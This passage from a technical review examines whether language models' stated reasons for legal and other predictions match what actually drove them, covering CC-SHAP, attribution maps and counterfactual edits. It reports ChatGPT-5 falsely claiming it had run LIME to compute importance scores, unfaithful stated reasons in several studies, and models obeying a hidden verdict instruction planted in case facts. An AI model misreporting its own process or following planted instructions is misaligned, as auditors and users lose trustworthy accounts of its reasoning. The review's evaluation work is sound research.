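Legal reasoning also includes rules, and an attribution map has no scores for rules that are not in the input. For example, the Article 6 model might write that the Convention guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, but nothing in F1 to F6 corresponds to that sentence.

None of the ways of handling this is satisfactory. Counting the rule as an unmatched claim would lower precision from 1/2 to 1/3 and penalise the model for citing the law. Leaving rules out of the comparison avoids this, but the score then covers only the factual part of the argument, so a model that invented a rule would score as well as one that stated it correctly.

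The remaining option is to put the rule in the prompt, where the map can score it. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues included the text of each statute, though they did so because they could not be sure that the models had already learned it. But a model may behave differently when the rule is in the prompt than when it has to rely on its training, and a high score for the rule's text would not show that the model applied it correctly.

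The same researchers found that case descriptions in two widely used datasets, one Indian and one from the ECtHR, often accidentally name the provisions that the model is supposed to predict. To hide these provisions, they replaced every number in the text with a fixed character. They say that dates and sums of money seldom matter for this task, but in a case about delay, this step would erase relevant years such as 2008 and 2019.

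### Comparisons with another model's cues

Producing a map for a large model takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use a simpler model as the reference. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label about 102,000 film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explain each label. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. A linear classifier gives every word a fixed weight for each label, which shows whether the word counts for or against that label. Patil then calculated what share of the five strongest words for the label, and of the five strongest against it, appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

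These are the results with logistic regression as the reference:

| Texts | Supporting words mentioned: right label / wrong label | Contradicting words mentioned: right label / wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 52% / 30% | 12% / 21% |
| News stories | 53% / 47% | 15% / 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% / 21% | 13% / 20% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones. Patil takes this as a sign that the explanations follow real evidence in the text. But in the experiments, "supporting" is defined by the linear classifier's label. When DeepSeek-R1 chose a different label, an accurate explanation of its choice would tend to mention words counted as contradicting. Some of the pattern may therefore only reflect the two models disagreeing about the label.

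The classifier's words also don't seem to matter much to DeepSeek-R1. Deleting the supporting words from the news stories left its accuracy at 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after deleting random words, and about 7% of its answers differed between the two conditions. Patil says that the method measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to the model, and that matching words misses paraphrases. A legal version could show whether a model's reasoning mentions the words that usually go with violations, but not whether the NGO's name affected a particular prediction.

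### Comparisons with the model's own behaviour

Huang and colleagues' early comparison, in which ChatGPT scored the words of film reviews, used the same model for both explanations, but the disagreements it found are hard to interpret. The sentences averaged 18 words, and ChatGPT used fewer than three distinct scores per sentence when it explained before answering. Most words were tied, so any rank correlation depended heavily on how the researchers broke the ties.

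Asking for the scores also changed the predictions. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the reviews correctly when it only had to answer, 85% when it first scored every word, and 80% when it first listed the most important words. A map computed with a plain prompt would therefore describe the model behaving differently from how it behaved when it wrote the explanation, so comparing the two requires using the same prompt for both.

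More recent models still do poorly when they rate the importance of their own inputs. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. The models had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and rate the importance of each field or word. The researchers then deleted the highest-rated parts first and measured how well the model still performed, on a scale where lower means a better explanation. The models' own ratings scored 0.13 to 0.32, while two methods that alter the records and rerun the model scored below 0.1. The test favours such methods, but the gap appeared with all three models.

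The models also contradicted themselves. With a different style of prompt, Claude and Llama often ranked the fields quite differently for the same pair of records, with a Kendall's tau mostly between 0 and 0.5. Teofili and colleagues then asked each model which changes would reverse its answer, and compared those fields with the ones it had scored highest. For ChatGPT-5, about a third of the fields it would change were among its top-scoring ones, but they carried 72% to 78% of the total score. So the same explanations look inconsistent by top-*k* overlap and fairly consistent by share of influence. (The paper's text calls Claude the more consistent model, which does not fit these figures.)

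When the researchers asked how the models had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, which would have required rerunning the model many times. Several of its answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

Teofili and colleagues do find a use for these scores. Their method, ELLMER, collects the features that a model names under several prompts and mainly alters those, which reduces the computation needed for an attribution map by a factor of ten or more with little loss of quality. This shortcut is risky for a legal audit, however, because the search may never test the NGO if the model never names it.

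The study by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing ordinary stated reasons in recent models. It covered eight settings of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. In one task, the models read 100 invented client profiles with 18 features each, chose one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that had mattered most. The researchers measured each feature's influence by its necessity, which is how often the choice changed when they changed only that feature, and its sufficiency, which is how often the choice stayed the same when they hid all the other features. In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was.

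The models' rankings of their three reasons correlated with measured influence at an average of about 0.35 for the advisors and 0.43 to 0.58 for the risky prompts. In 58% of the advisors' responses, at least one feature the model had not named had more measured influence than the weakest reason it named. This happened even though the models were prompted to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome.

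The 58% probably makes the explanations look worse than they are, because it compares the weakest of three named features with the strongest of 15 others. The researchers tested each feature only three times, so some of the 15 will have scored high by luck. The rate was much lower for the risky prompts (26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency), where there were at most one or two unnamed features to compare. But the number of unnamed features doesn't fully explain the problem, since the three strongest unnamed features for the advisors had an average necessity of 0.56, almost the same as the 0.58 for the three that the models named.

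In the risk task, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules more often than any other feature, although openly harmful requests influenced the ratings more. The researchers suggest that models may name what seems most serious. A legal model could similarly cite the four-year wait because courts give that kind of reason. More reasoning reduced some omissions. For the advisors, the share of GPT-5.4's responses that left out a feature with higher sufficiency fell from 76% with reasoning turned off to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named reasons improved less steadily.

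A simpler check is to delete whatever the model cites. In *SAE-Audit*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave exactly the same probability for 37% of clinical trials after the researchers removed all the evidence it had quoted. Other passages may have repeated that evidence, and models tend to round their probabilities, so some quotations may have mattered even where the probability stayed the same.

### Evidence from legal text

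Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation for legal predictions, but did not compare them. They trained a small model to predict which statutes apply to a case. The model gives each sentence an attention weight for each statute, and up to three sentences with the highest weights serve as the explanation. Separately, they asked Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, two small and now dated models, whether a statute applied and why.

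The researchers tested the attention-based explanations by deleting text. On Indian cases, removing the selected sentences reversed 43% of the predictions, and keeping only those sentences preserved 71%. On ECtHR cases, the figures were 12% and 90%. The researchers suggest that the ECtHR texts are repetitive, so other sentences can replace the deleted ones. If so, a written explanation could cite a different paragraph about the same event and be just as accurate, yet score zero for overlap with the selected sentences.

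The paper's own authors scored the written explanations from 0 to 2, with averages between 1.71 and 1.95. They scored only explanations of correct predictions, judging whether the text was clear, correct and specific to the case. *Vichara* (2026), a study of Indian appeals, had three practising advocates rate how well each explanation connected the facts to the predicted outcome. Both sets of ratings measure how plausible the explanations are.

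The written explanations in the statute study and the attention weights come from different models, so matching them would not fill the gap. The language models also read a summary of at most 25 sentences, while the attention model could read up to 150. A proper test would need an attribution map of the language model itself, computed on the same text and prompt that produced its reasoning.

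## Comparing the inputs behind the answer with those behind the explanation

Matching an explanation's claims to the facts of a case takes considerable judgement. Another design avoids this by ignoring the explanation's meaning. Researchers compute one attribution map for the model's answer and another for the words of its explanation, then compare the two. If the four-year wait influenced both the answer and the explanation most, the maps will look alike, however the model phrased the point.

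Wiegreffe and colleagues tried an early version of this comparison in 2021 with models based on T5, a text generator from Google. They checked whether the input tokens that mattered most for the label also mattered for the explanation. The explanations passed, but Parcalabescu and Frank suspect that the threshold for passing was too lenient. Their measure, CC-SHAP, gives a continuous score between −1 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

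### How CC-SHAP works

The calculation starts with the input's Shapley values for the answer. CC-SHAP normally scores tokens, but whole facts are easier to follow.

The explanation takes more work to analyze because the model writes it one token at a time, and each token has its own probability and therefore its own set of Shapley values. For example, the value of F2 for the word "four" is the average change in the probability of "four" when F2 is added to the other facts. The request for an explanation also affects what the model writes, but CC-SHAP compares only the contributions of the original input.

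Raw values are hard to compare because some words have much higher probabilities than others. CC-SHAP therefore divides each value by the total size of all the values for the same output token:

r<sub>j,t</sub> = φ<sub>j,t</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> |φ<sub>i,t</sub>|

Here φ<sub>j,t</sub> is the Shapley value of input *j* for output token *t*. The ratio has the same sign as the Shapley value, so an input that makes a token less likely has a negative ratio. For the answer in the Article 6 case, the absolute Shapley values add up to 0.50, so F2's value of 0.175 gives a ratio of 0.35.

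The next step averages the ratios over all *T* tokens of the explanation:

c<sub>j</sub> = (r<sub>j,1</sub> + r<sub>j,2</sub> + … + r<sub>j,T</sub>) / T

Suppose, to keep the example small, that the explanation consists of just two tokens, "four" and "2019":

| Fact | Answer | "four" | "2019" | Explanation (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: sued in 2008 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F2: first hearing four years later | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
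| F3: applicant asked for two adjournments | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| F4: final judgment in 2019 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| F5: well-known NGO | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| F6: named region | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's ratios *a* and the explanation's averages *c*:

CC-SHAP = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / ( √Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>² × √Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>² )

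Here the score is 0.2075 / (0.490 × 0.583), or about 0.73. It would be 1 if both maps had the same proportions and −1 if they were exact opposites.

The averaging gives every token of the explanation the same weight. Even if the facts of the case barely affect the word "the", it counts as much as "four", because dividing by a tiny total turns negligible effects into large ratios. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for tokens that depend on almost none of the input, and they say such tokens are very rare.

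CC-SHAP also works for a chain of thought. But in Parcalabescu and Frank's printed examples, the answer's map comes from a prompt that asks only for the answer, while the explanation's map comes from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The score therefore compares the reasoning with an answer the model gave without reasoning step by step. If such reasoning would change the model's verdict, the two maps describe different decisions.

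### Reading a single score

The score of 0.73 is fairly high despite two serious mismatches. The NGO and the region (F5 and F6) together have 0.45 of the answer's weight but only 0.05 of the explanation's. The score is high mainly because of the strong match on F2, which supplies 0.1575 of the 0.2075 in the numerator.

The score also needs a baseline. An explanation that drew equally on all six facts would score 0.75, slightly more than the model's explanation, without reflecting anything about this particular prediction. Whenever most facts push in the same direction, two maps will score well above zero even if they have no special connection.

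A simple remedy is to report the weight of each group of inputs alongside the score. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) did this for four models that read both images and text in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* Images contributed significantly more to the explanations than to the answers, and the difference was larger for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. A lawyer could group the facts by legal relevance. In the Article 6 case, this shows that the legally relevant facts (F1 to F4) have 55% of the answer's weight but 95% of the explanation's.

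The signs of the ratios can also be misleading. The applicant's adjournments (F3) make "violation" less likely, so their ratio for the answer is negative. But they make the words "two adjournments" more likely, so F3 will have a positive ratio for an explanation that discusses them. Suppose the model adds a passage on the adjournments and the explanation's ratios become 0.10, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.00. The reasoning is now more complete, but the score drops from 0.73 to 0.61.

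An explanation can score high without mentioning the inputs that mattered to the answer. CC-SHAP measures which inputs prompted the explanation's words, and these can differ from what the words are about. If the NGO's name led the model to emphasize the four-year wait, F5 could have a large ratio for an explanation that never mentions the NGO, and the score might be close to 1. Checking which facts the explanation cites would catch the omission, so CC-SHAP cannot replace that check.

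### The original comparison

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and several existing tests on 11 open models, the largest with 40 billion parameters. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon from 2023, and the much older GPT-2. Each test used 100 examples from each of five tasks, none of them legal. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, choose which of two statements defied common sense, make causal judgements, resolve ambiguous pronouns and make logical deductions.

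Mean CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, and most were close to zero. Models tuned for chat usually scored higher than their base versions. They did so in 28 of 30 comparisons across tasks and types of explanation for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, but in only 11 of 20 for Falcon, which is about what would be expected by chance. Larger models did not score consistently higher or lower than smaller ones.

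The existing tests gave widely different results for the same models. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of the explanations from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model passed a hint test, and 65% passed a test that inserts a word into the input. An explanation fails the second test if the inserted word changes the answer and the explanation does not mention the word.

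GPT-2's results show how a test's design can determine its outcome. The model's answers mostly stayed the same when researchers changed its input or its reasoning. On the same task, it scored 100% on the hint test and on paraphrased reasoning, where an unchanged answer counts as a pass. It scored 0% when the researchers cut its reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with dots, where an unchanged answer counts as a failure. Its CC-SHAP scores on this task were 0.05 and 0.00.

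Weak edits may be another source of disagreement. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, examined 16 existing sets of chains of thought in which another team had put a mistake into one step. They had a language model grade each edit from 0 (no meaningful change) to 3 (clearly supports a different answer). Its grades correlated closely with a person's (0.89). In every set, more than half of the edits scored 0 or 1. Changing the applicant's two adjournments to three would be a similarly weak edit, so an unchanged verdict would not be evidence that the model had ignored its reasoning.

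CC-SHAP does not need hand-made edits, although it still masks parts of the input to calculate Shapley values. It also shows changes that the other tests miss. In one example, Parcalabescu and Frank added the word "outside" to a question about reading. For four of the five models they show, the map for the answer stayed much the same, but the map for the explanation changed markedly. A test based only on the answer would have detected no effect.

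However, CC-SHAP agreed only weakly with the other tests on individual examples. It agreed most with the word-insertion test, but their correlation reached 0.1 in fewer than half of the 55 model-task combinations. There is no accepted right answer to check the tests against, so these results cannot show which test to trust.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these methods, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they examine only how outputs respond to inputs. Self-consistency means that the model's answer and explanation fit together. In their view, it is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

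This can happen because a model may produce its answer and its explanation in different ways. In the Article 6 case, it might reach the verdict by associating the years 2008 and 2019 with violations, but write the explanation by calculating the delay. The verdict and the explanation would both rely on F1 and F4, so the maps could match perfectly even though the calculation had no role in the verdict.

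Passing a test is also provisional, because a later test may expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a police interrogation, where it can take hours to catch a suspect in a contradiction. They would prefer a test closer to a lie detector, which looks for internal signs that are hard to suppress. Le and colleagues (2026) likewise write that a model with a self-consistent explanation may still have reached its answer by a different internal process, and that detecting this requires internal analysis.

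The argument that consistency is not enough for faithfulness is convincing, but the claim that faithfulness requires consistency is less secure when the measure is CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank say that an explanation is faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation. But the passage about the adjournments made the explanation more complete and lowered its score. An honest explanation might also mention the NGO in half a sentence and spend a page on the delays because they are harder to explain. Averaging over tokens would then give the NGO little weight, even though the explanation had disclosed it. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful.

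### Results from newer models

Later studies report much higher scores. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, applied CC-SHAP to six open models from 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These are the scores for the uncompressed models:

| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | Checking health claims | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
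| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

On the first task, no model in the original comparison averaged more than 0.18. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. The CC-SHAP scores support this for Qwen, especially on common-sense questions, but not for Llama, where the larger model did no better on any of the three tasks.

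The study was mainly about quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with less precision. This matters to a law firm that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep files confidential. Quantization lowered the CC-SHAP score by 0.05 on average, but one 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.74 to 0.28 on the first task. The tests also continued to disagree. For one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B, the share of explanations that passed a hint test fell from 90% to 42%, while the CC-SHAP score rose from 0.82 to 0.90.

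Self-consistency scores for the same model vary so much between studies that it would be premature to conclude that newer models are more self-consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) applied their own adaptation of CC-SHAP to 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails. The LLaMA 2 7B base model scored about 0.97, whereas its averages in the original comparison ranged from −0.19 to 0.09. The cause is unclear because the tasks, prompts and code all differ, but a score from one study is not a useful benchmark for another.

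The phishing results also show that a model can have a high consistency score and still be poor at detecting phishing. LLaMA 2 7B caught only 8 of the 20 phishing emails and Llama 3 8B only 6, although both had CC-SHAP scores above 0.95. WizardLM-2-7B caught 16 with a score of 0.12. This is a small sample, but *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also found almost the same consistency scores for right and wrong answers, using about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 multiple-choice answers from two small Llama 3 models.

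### Other ways to compare the two maps

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* keeps the basic design of CC-SHAP but replaces Shapley values with LIME or integrated gradients, which are faster. It also compares the maps by Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the order of the inputs. In the Article 6 case, the score is about 0.27 instead of 0.73, because F5 and F6 rank second and third for the answer but near the bottom for the explanation.

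The measure used to compare attribution maps can change whether explanations look more consistent under LIME or integrated gradients. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of hard science questions, cosine similarity averaged 0.16 with LIME and 0.02 with integrated gradients, while rank correlation averaged 0.11 with LIME and 0.45 with integrated gradients.

The researchers prefer rank correlation to cosine similarity because it separates explanations more clearly. They sampled five explanations for each answer. With LIME on common-sense questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.08 for the worst of the five and 0.09 for the best, while the rank correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.32. In one example, the model correctly chose "windy" in a question about sails. The explanation with the highest rank correlation said that wind fills sails, and the one with the lowest focused on calm seas.

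But a wide spread could also come from noise. If it reflected real differences in quality, LIME and integrated gradients should often rank the same explanation first. They did so only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Chance would produce the same figures with five explanations to choose from, though the paper calls this moderate agreement. In the paper's view, the two methods capture different notions of importance. Either way, someone who wants the most self-consistent of several explanations could get a different one by changing the attribution method.

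These results all describe how the scores behave. Testing whether CC-SHAP favours faithful explanations requires models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create such models in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the knowledge stored in them.

### The cost on a long judgment

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes for one short example. At that rate, the 428,000 explanations in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* would have taken more than three years on one machine, so the researchers used faster methods.

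A court judgment would take far longer to process than a short question. A text of *p* tokens needs 2*p* + 1 masked versions, so a short example of 100 tokens needs 201 and a judgment of 10,000 tokens needs 20,001. Even if each run took no longer than before, explaining one answer about the judgment would take almost seven hours. If the time per run grew in proportion to the length of the text, it would take about four weeks.

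Scoring whole paragraphs makes this manageable. The researcher masks paragraphs and records how the probabilities of the verdict and of each word in the explanation change. The remaining steps are the same. Under the same rule, a judgment with 60 paragraphs needs 121 masked versions, which would take between two minutes and four hours on the same assumptions. The researcher could use some of the time saved to run more masked versions, since 121 is a tiny sample of the possible combinations of 60 paragraphs.

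If one paragraph contained both the four-year wait and the NGO's name, it could have a high ratio for both the answer and the explanation, even if the NGO's name drove the answer and the wait drove the explanation. To separate the two, a researcher could start with paragraphs and then split the highest-scoring ones into sentences.

When a closed model doesn't provide word probabilities, counting verdicts over many runs can replace them for the answer, but not for the explanation, because the model will rarely write the same explanation twice. CC-SHAP is therefore practical only when the provider releases the probability of each word or the model's weights are available.

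No published study appears to have used CC-SHAP on legal text. Classifiers such as the one El Kacemi and colleagues tested write no explanation, so there is nothing to compare with the attributions for the answer. Chen and colleagues' work on generative models comes closer, because their 1,024 masked versions of each case are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the ten phrases they chose. To apply CC-SHAP, they would also need to have each model explain its verdict and measure the probability of the explanation's words given each of those versions.

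## Changing the law or the facts to test a stated reason

Counterfactual tests don't require an attribution map. A researcher changes one thing in the input, such as a fact or the legal provision at issue, runs the model again, and compares the verdicts and the reasons. If the verdict changes, the new reasons should reflect the edit. If the edit removes the basis for a reason the model gave, the verdict should become less likely. The simplest versions need only the model's text output, so they also work on closed models. The hint tests described earlier are also counterfactual tests, but they add a suggested answer to the input instead of changing the case.

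### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test that Parcalabescu and Frank later compared with CC-SHAP. An editing model inserts a word or short phrase that changes the prediction, and the explanation of the new prediction fails the test if it does not mention the insertion.

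In one example, the input describes a man in a black suit, and a model has to classify whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. Its answer is that the sentence may or may not be true, because not all men are tall. When the editor changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly labels the sentence a contradiction. But its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

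Atanasova and colleagues tested small models based on T5 on three sets of questions about inference and common sense. They inserted text from the editor as well as random adjectives and adverbs, and at least one insertion exposed a failing explanation for 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. They tried a limited number of insertions per question, and more would probably have exposed more failures, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

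A failed test does not prove an explanation false, either. An inserted word may change the model's answer indirectly, by making the model focus on other words, and an explanation that names those words could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare. Some of the insertions, such as "a semi-formal drummer", also make little sense.

The natural way to apply the test to the Article 6 case is to remove F5, the sentence about the NGO. Without F5, the probability of "violation" is still 0.775, so the verdict stays the same and the test does not detect the NGO's large effect.

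The test works better on a borderline case. Suppose the file contains only F3 (the applicant's adjournments) and F4 (the final judgment in 2019). On the figures used earlier, the model gives "violation" a probability of 0.45 and predicts no violation. Adding the NGO raises the probability to 0.575 and changes the verdict to "violation". If the new reasoning cites only the date of the judgment, it fails the test. A lawyer auditing a model should therefore test borderline cases, or record probabilities as well as verdicts.

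The same caution applies to reasons that do appear in the model's explanation. F2, the four-year wait, contributed more than any other fact, but deleting it lowers the probability to 0.725 and leaves the verdict unchanged, because the verdict had enough support without it.

Atanasova and colleagues also proposed testing in the other direction, by building a new input from the stated reasons and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In one task, the model had to pick which of two sentences defied common sense. One model rejected "Monkeys have long necks" and explained that monkeys have short necks. When the researchers paired the rejected sentence with that explanation, the model picked the explanation as the nonsensical one. Between 23% and 40% of explanations on this task failed this way. The method is hard to extend to law because someone has to turn the reasons into a complete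 new input. Even with short sentences, the researchers managed this for fewer than half of examples in a second dataset and for none in the third.

### Changing a fact that decides the case

In law, the correct effect of some edits to a case is known in advance. If an offence requires intent, for example, removing intent from the facts should rule out a conviction for that offence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, used such edits to build 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, one version supports the charge, and the other changes a single decisive condition, such as an element of the offence or the defendant's culpability, while keeping the remaining facts as similar as possible.

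They also took 270 cases from two other collections and weakened the evidence by withholding decisive facts or leaving only the accusation. Qwen3-8B still found the charge established in 85% of the weakened versions from one collection and 63% from the other. It wrongly rejected the charge in fewer than 4% of the well-supported versions. The experiment shows that the model's verdicts often did not depend on the decisive evidence. It does not show whether its stated reasons would have reflected this, because the model gave only a verdict.

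A model can also learn to pass such a test without learning the legal point. After fine-tuning on the matched pairs, Qwen3-8B had an F-score of about 99 on new pairs of the same kind. But it found the charge established in 94% and 97% of the weakened cases, more often than before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts specific to how they constructed the pairs. A good score on one kind of edit may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles another.

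Stronger models also miss changes that matter. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited short criminal cases in ways that should alter which statutes apply, for example by replacing intent with negligence or adding self-defence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should. A prompt that asked for more reasoning raised this only to 0.75. The paper counts any change of answer in this score, even a change to the wrong statute. The score for choosing the correct statutes was 0.69.

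FACET, a working paper that Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula posted on the research site SSRN in 2026, tests the stated reasons more directly. According to Sadhu and colleagues, it edits the facts of US tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether the factors the model cites for the outcome change accordingly. The cited factors changed when they were moderately canonical but not when they were highly canonical. One possible reason is that models cite the textbook factors regardless of the facts. Such a model might still cite the length of the proceedings in the Article 6 case after an edit had shortened them to a few months, but stop mentioning the adjournments once an edit had removed them.

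### Changing the law

Editing the law while keeping the facts is a more direct way to test whether a cited rule matters. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revised statutes in 31 ways, such as widening the group of people covered, removing a condition or changing the punishment, and tested five models that predict judgments. According to the conference slides, the models were reliable when a revision should have made no difference, but struggled when it required a new outcome. A model whose predictions depend little on the statute would show this pattern, since ignoring an irrelevant amendment gives the right answer. The models also did worse when a revision was implicit in the wording than when it was explicit, which suggests that they may rely on keywords.

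In their October 2026 audit, Sadhu and colleagues applied a similar test to models that explain their answers. They kept the facts fixed and swapped the legal authority in the question for an unrelated one. In their example, staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. A model should find a violation when asked about Article 8, the right to private life, but should probably find none when asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

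"Authority" has a loose meaning in some tasks. With US Supreme Court opinions, the researchers swapped one subject area for another, such as criminal procedure for economic activity, and asked whether the opinion belonged to the new area. With ContractNLI, they swapped an obligation to give notice of compelled disclosure for a ban on solicitation. But with CaseHOLD, they changed only the name of the cited precedent, to "Doe v. Roe", and kept the question and the five possible holdings the same.

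The seven models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, and the last column covers only cases where the two authorities lead to different correct answers.

| Task | Verdict changed, main sample | Verdict changed, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (Article 8 or Article 3) | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
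| US Supreme Court (criminal procedure or economic activity) | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | 0–21.7% | Not applicable |

A second pair of authorities for each court gave similar results. Replacing Article 6 with Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, changed 46.4% to 65.5% of verdicts.

Neither size nor legal training reliably made verdicts more responsive. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the study, but in only 40.0% of the ECtHR cases. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed 33.3% of its ECtHR verdicts, compared with 26.7% for the general-purpose model without that training. Legal-Δ-14B's developers never released its exact base model, so Sadhu and colleagues attached the legal training to the closest public one.

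### What a changed or unchanged verdict means

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. The high rate of naming is uninformative because the prompt told the models to name their authority, and in three of the four tasks the question already contained it. But the gap between the two rates is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect model would sometimes keep its verdict when the authority changed. In the worked case, for example, a state might breach both Article 6 and Article 14, so the same verdict would be right for both.

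In ContractNLI, the correct answers differed for only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40% of cases. The models changed theirs in 43.3% to 50.0%, which is only slightly too often, but many of the changes were to the wrong verdicts. The published percentages imply that Qwen3-8B changed 8 of the 12 verdicts that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that should not. Among the contracts for which Llama 3.1 8B gave two usable answers, it changed verdicts at nearly the same rate in both groups, 5 of the 10 that should have changed and 7 of the 15 that should not.

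For the two courts, the researchers drew new samples in which the correct answers always differed, so a model that applied the law correctly would have changed its verdict every time. In ECtHR cases, verdicts changed only 21.4% to 53.3% of the time. This is a poor result, since two independent coin tosses would differ half the time.

Still, an unchanged verdict in these samples shows only that one of the model's two answers was wrong. The model may have misapplied the article or not used it at all, and its stated reasoning would be unfaithful only in the second case. The experiment cannot distinguish the two cases, and these models often made mistakes, with accuracy on the original ECtHR question ranging from 48.1% to 88.9%. The correct answers are also less certain than they look, because the dataset lists the articles that the Court found violated, and an article may be missing because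 the applicant never raised it.

A changed verdict is ambiguous too, because the swap changes the question as well as the authority. A model might find fewer violations of Article 3 because it associates that article with torture, without applying any legal test to the facts. Some verdicts also change only because the model's answers are unstable. To estimate how many, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the ECtHR question without changing its meaning. This changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts across the five models tested. For each model, this was less than half the share changed by the swap. Most of the changes after a swap therefore probably reflect more than sensitivity to wording. In a separate experiment, when the case facts contained a hidden instruction to give a particular verdict, the models often gave it.

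The researchers also replaced the real authority with a placeholder that has no legal standing. For both Qwen3 models on ECtHR cases, this changed more verdicts than swapping in a different real article did (43.3% against 33.3% for the smaller model, and 51.7% against 31.0% for the larger). A careful model that had found a violation of Article 8 would also change its verdict here, because a state cannot violate an article that does not exist. The higher rates therefore may not mean that the models were reacting to any disturbance in the prompt.

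The low figures for CaseHOLD are the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. A precedent matters in law for the rule it stands for. Renaming it "Doe v. Roe" changes neither that rule nor which holding fits the passage, so a good model should keep its answer. Qwen3-8B did so in all 18 usable cases. The surrounding text may have been enough to identify the holding, with the name serving only as a label. A lawyer could also cite a case by name and reach the same answer with the name hidden.

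The samples are also small, with 30 cases per model in each setting and fewer where a model failed to give a usable answer. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-14B on the main ECtHR comparison runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. Of the 30 comparisons between pairs of models on the two courts, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The study therefore provides little evidence about which model is best, but it gives reason to doubt that the verdicts of small and mid-sized open models reliably follow the provision in the question, even when the models name it consistently.

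*LawShift* avoids one of these problems because it revises the content of a statute instead of asking about another one, but it checks only the predicted judgments. A better test of stated reasons would revise the rule in the prompt so that the outcome must change, then check whether the reasoning applies the new rule. In the Article 6 case, a researcher could supply a fictional rule under which proceedings are too long only if they exceed 15 years. A model that still predicted a violation and cited "the four-year wait" would be relying on something other than the rule in the prompt.

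### When the model settles on a verdict

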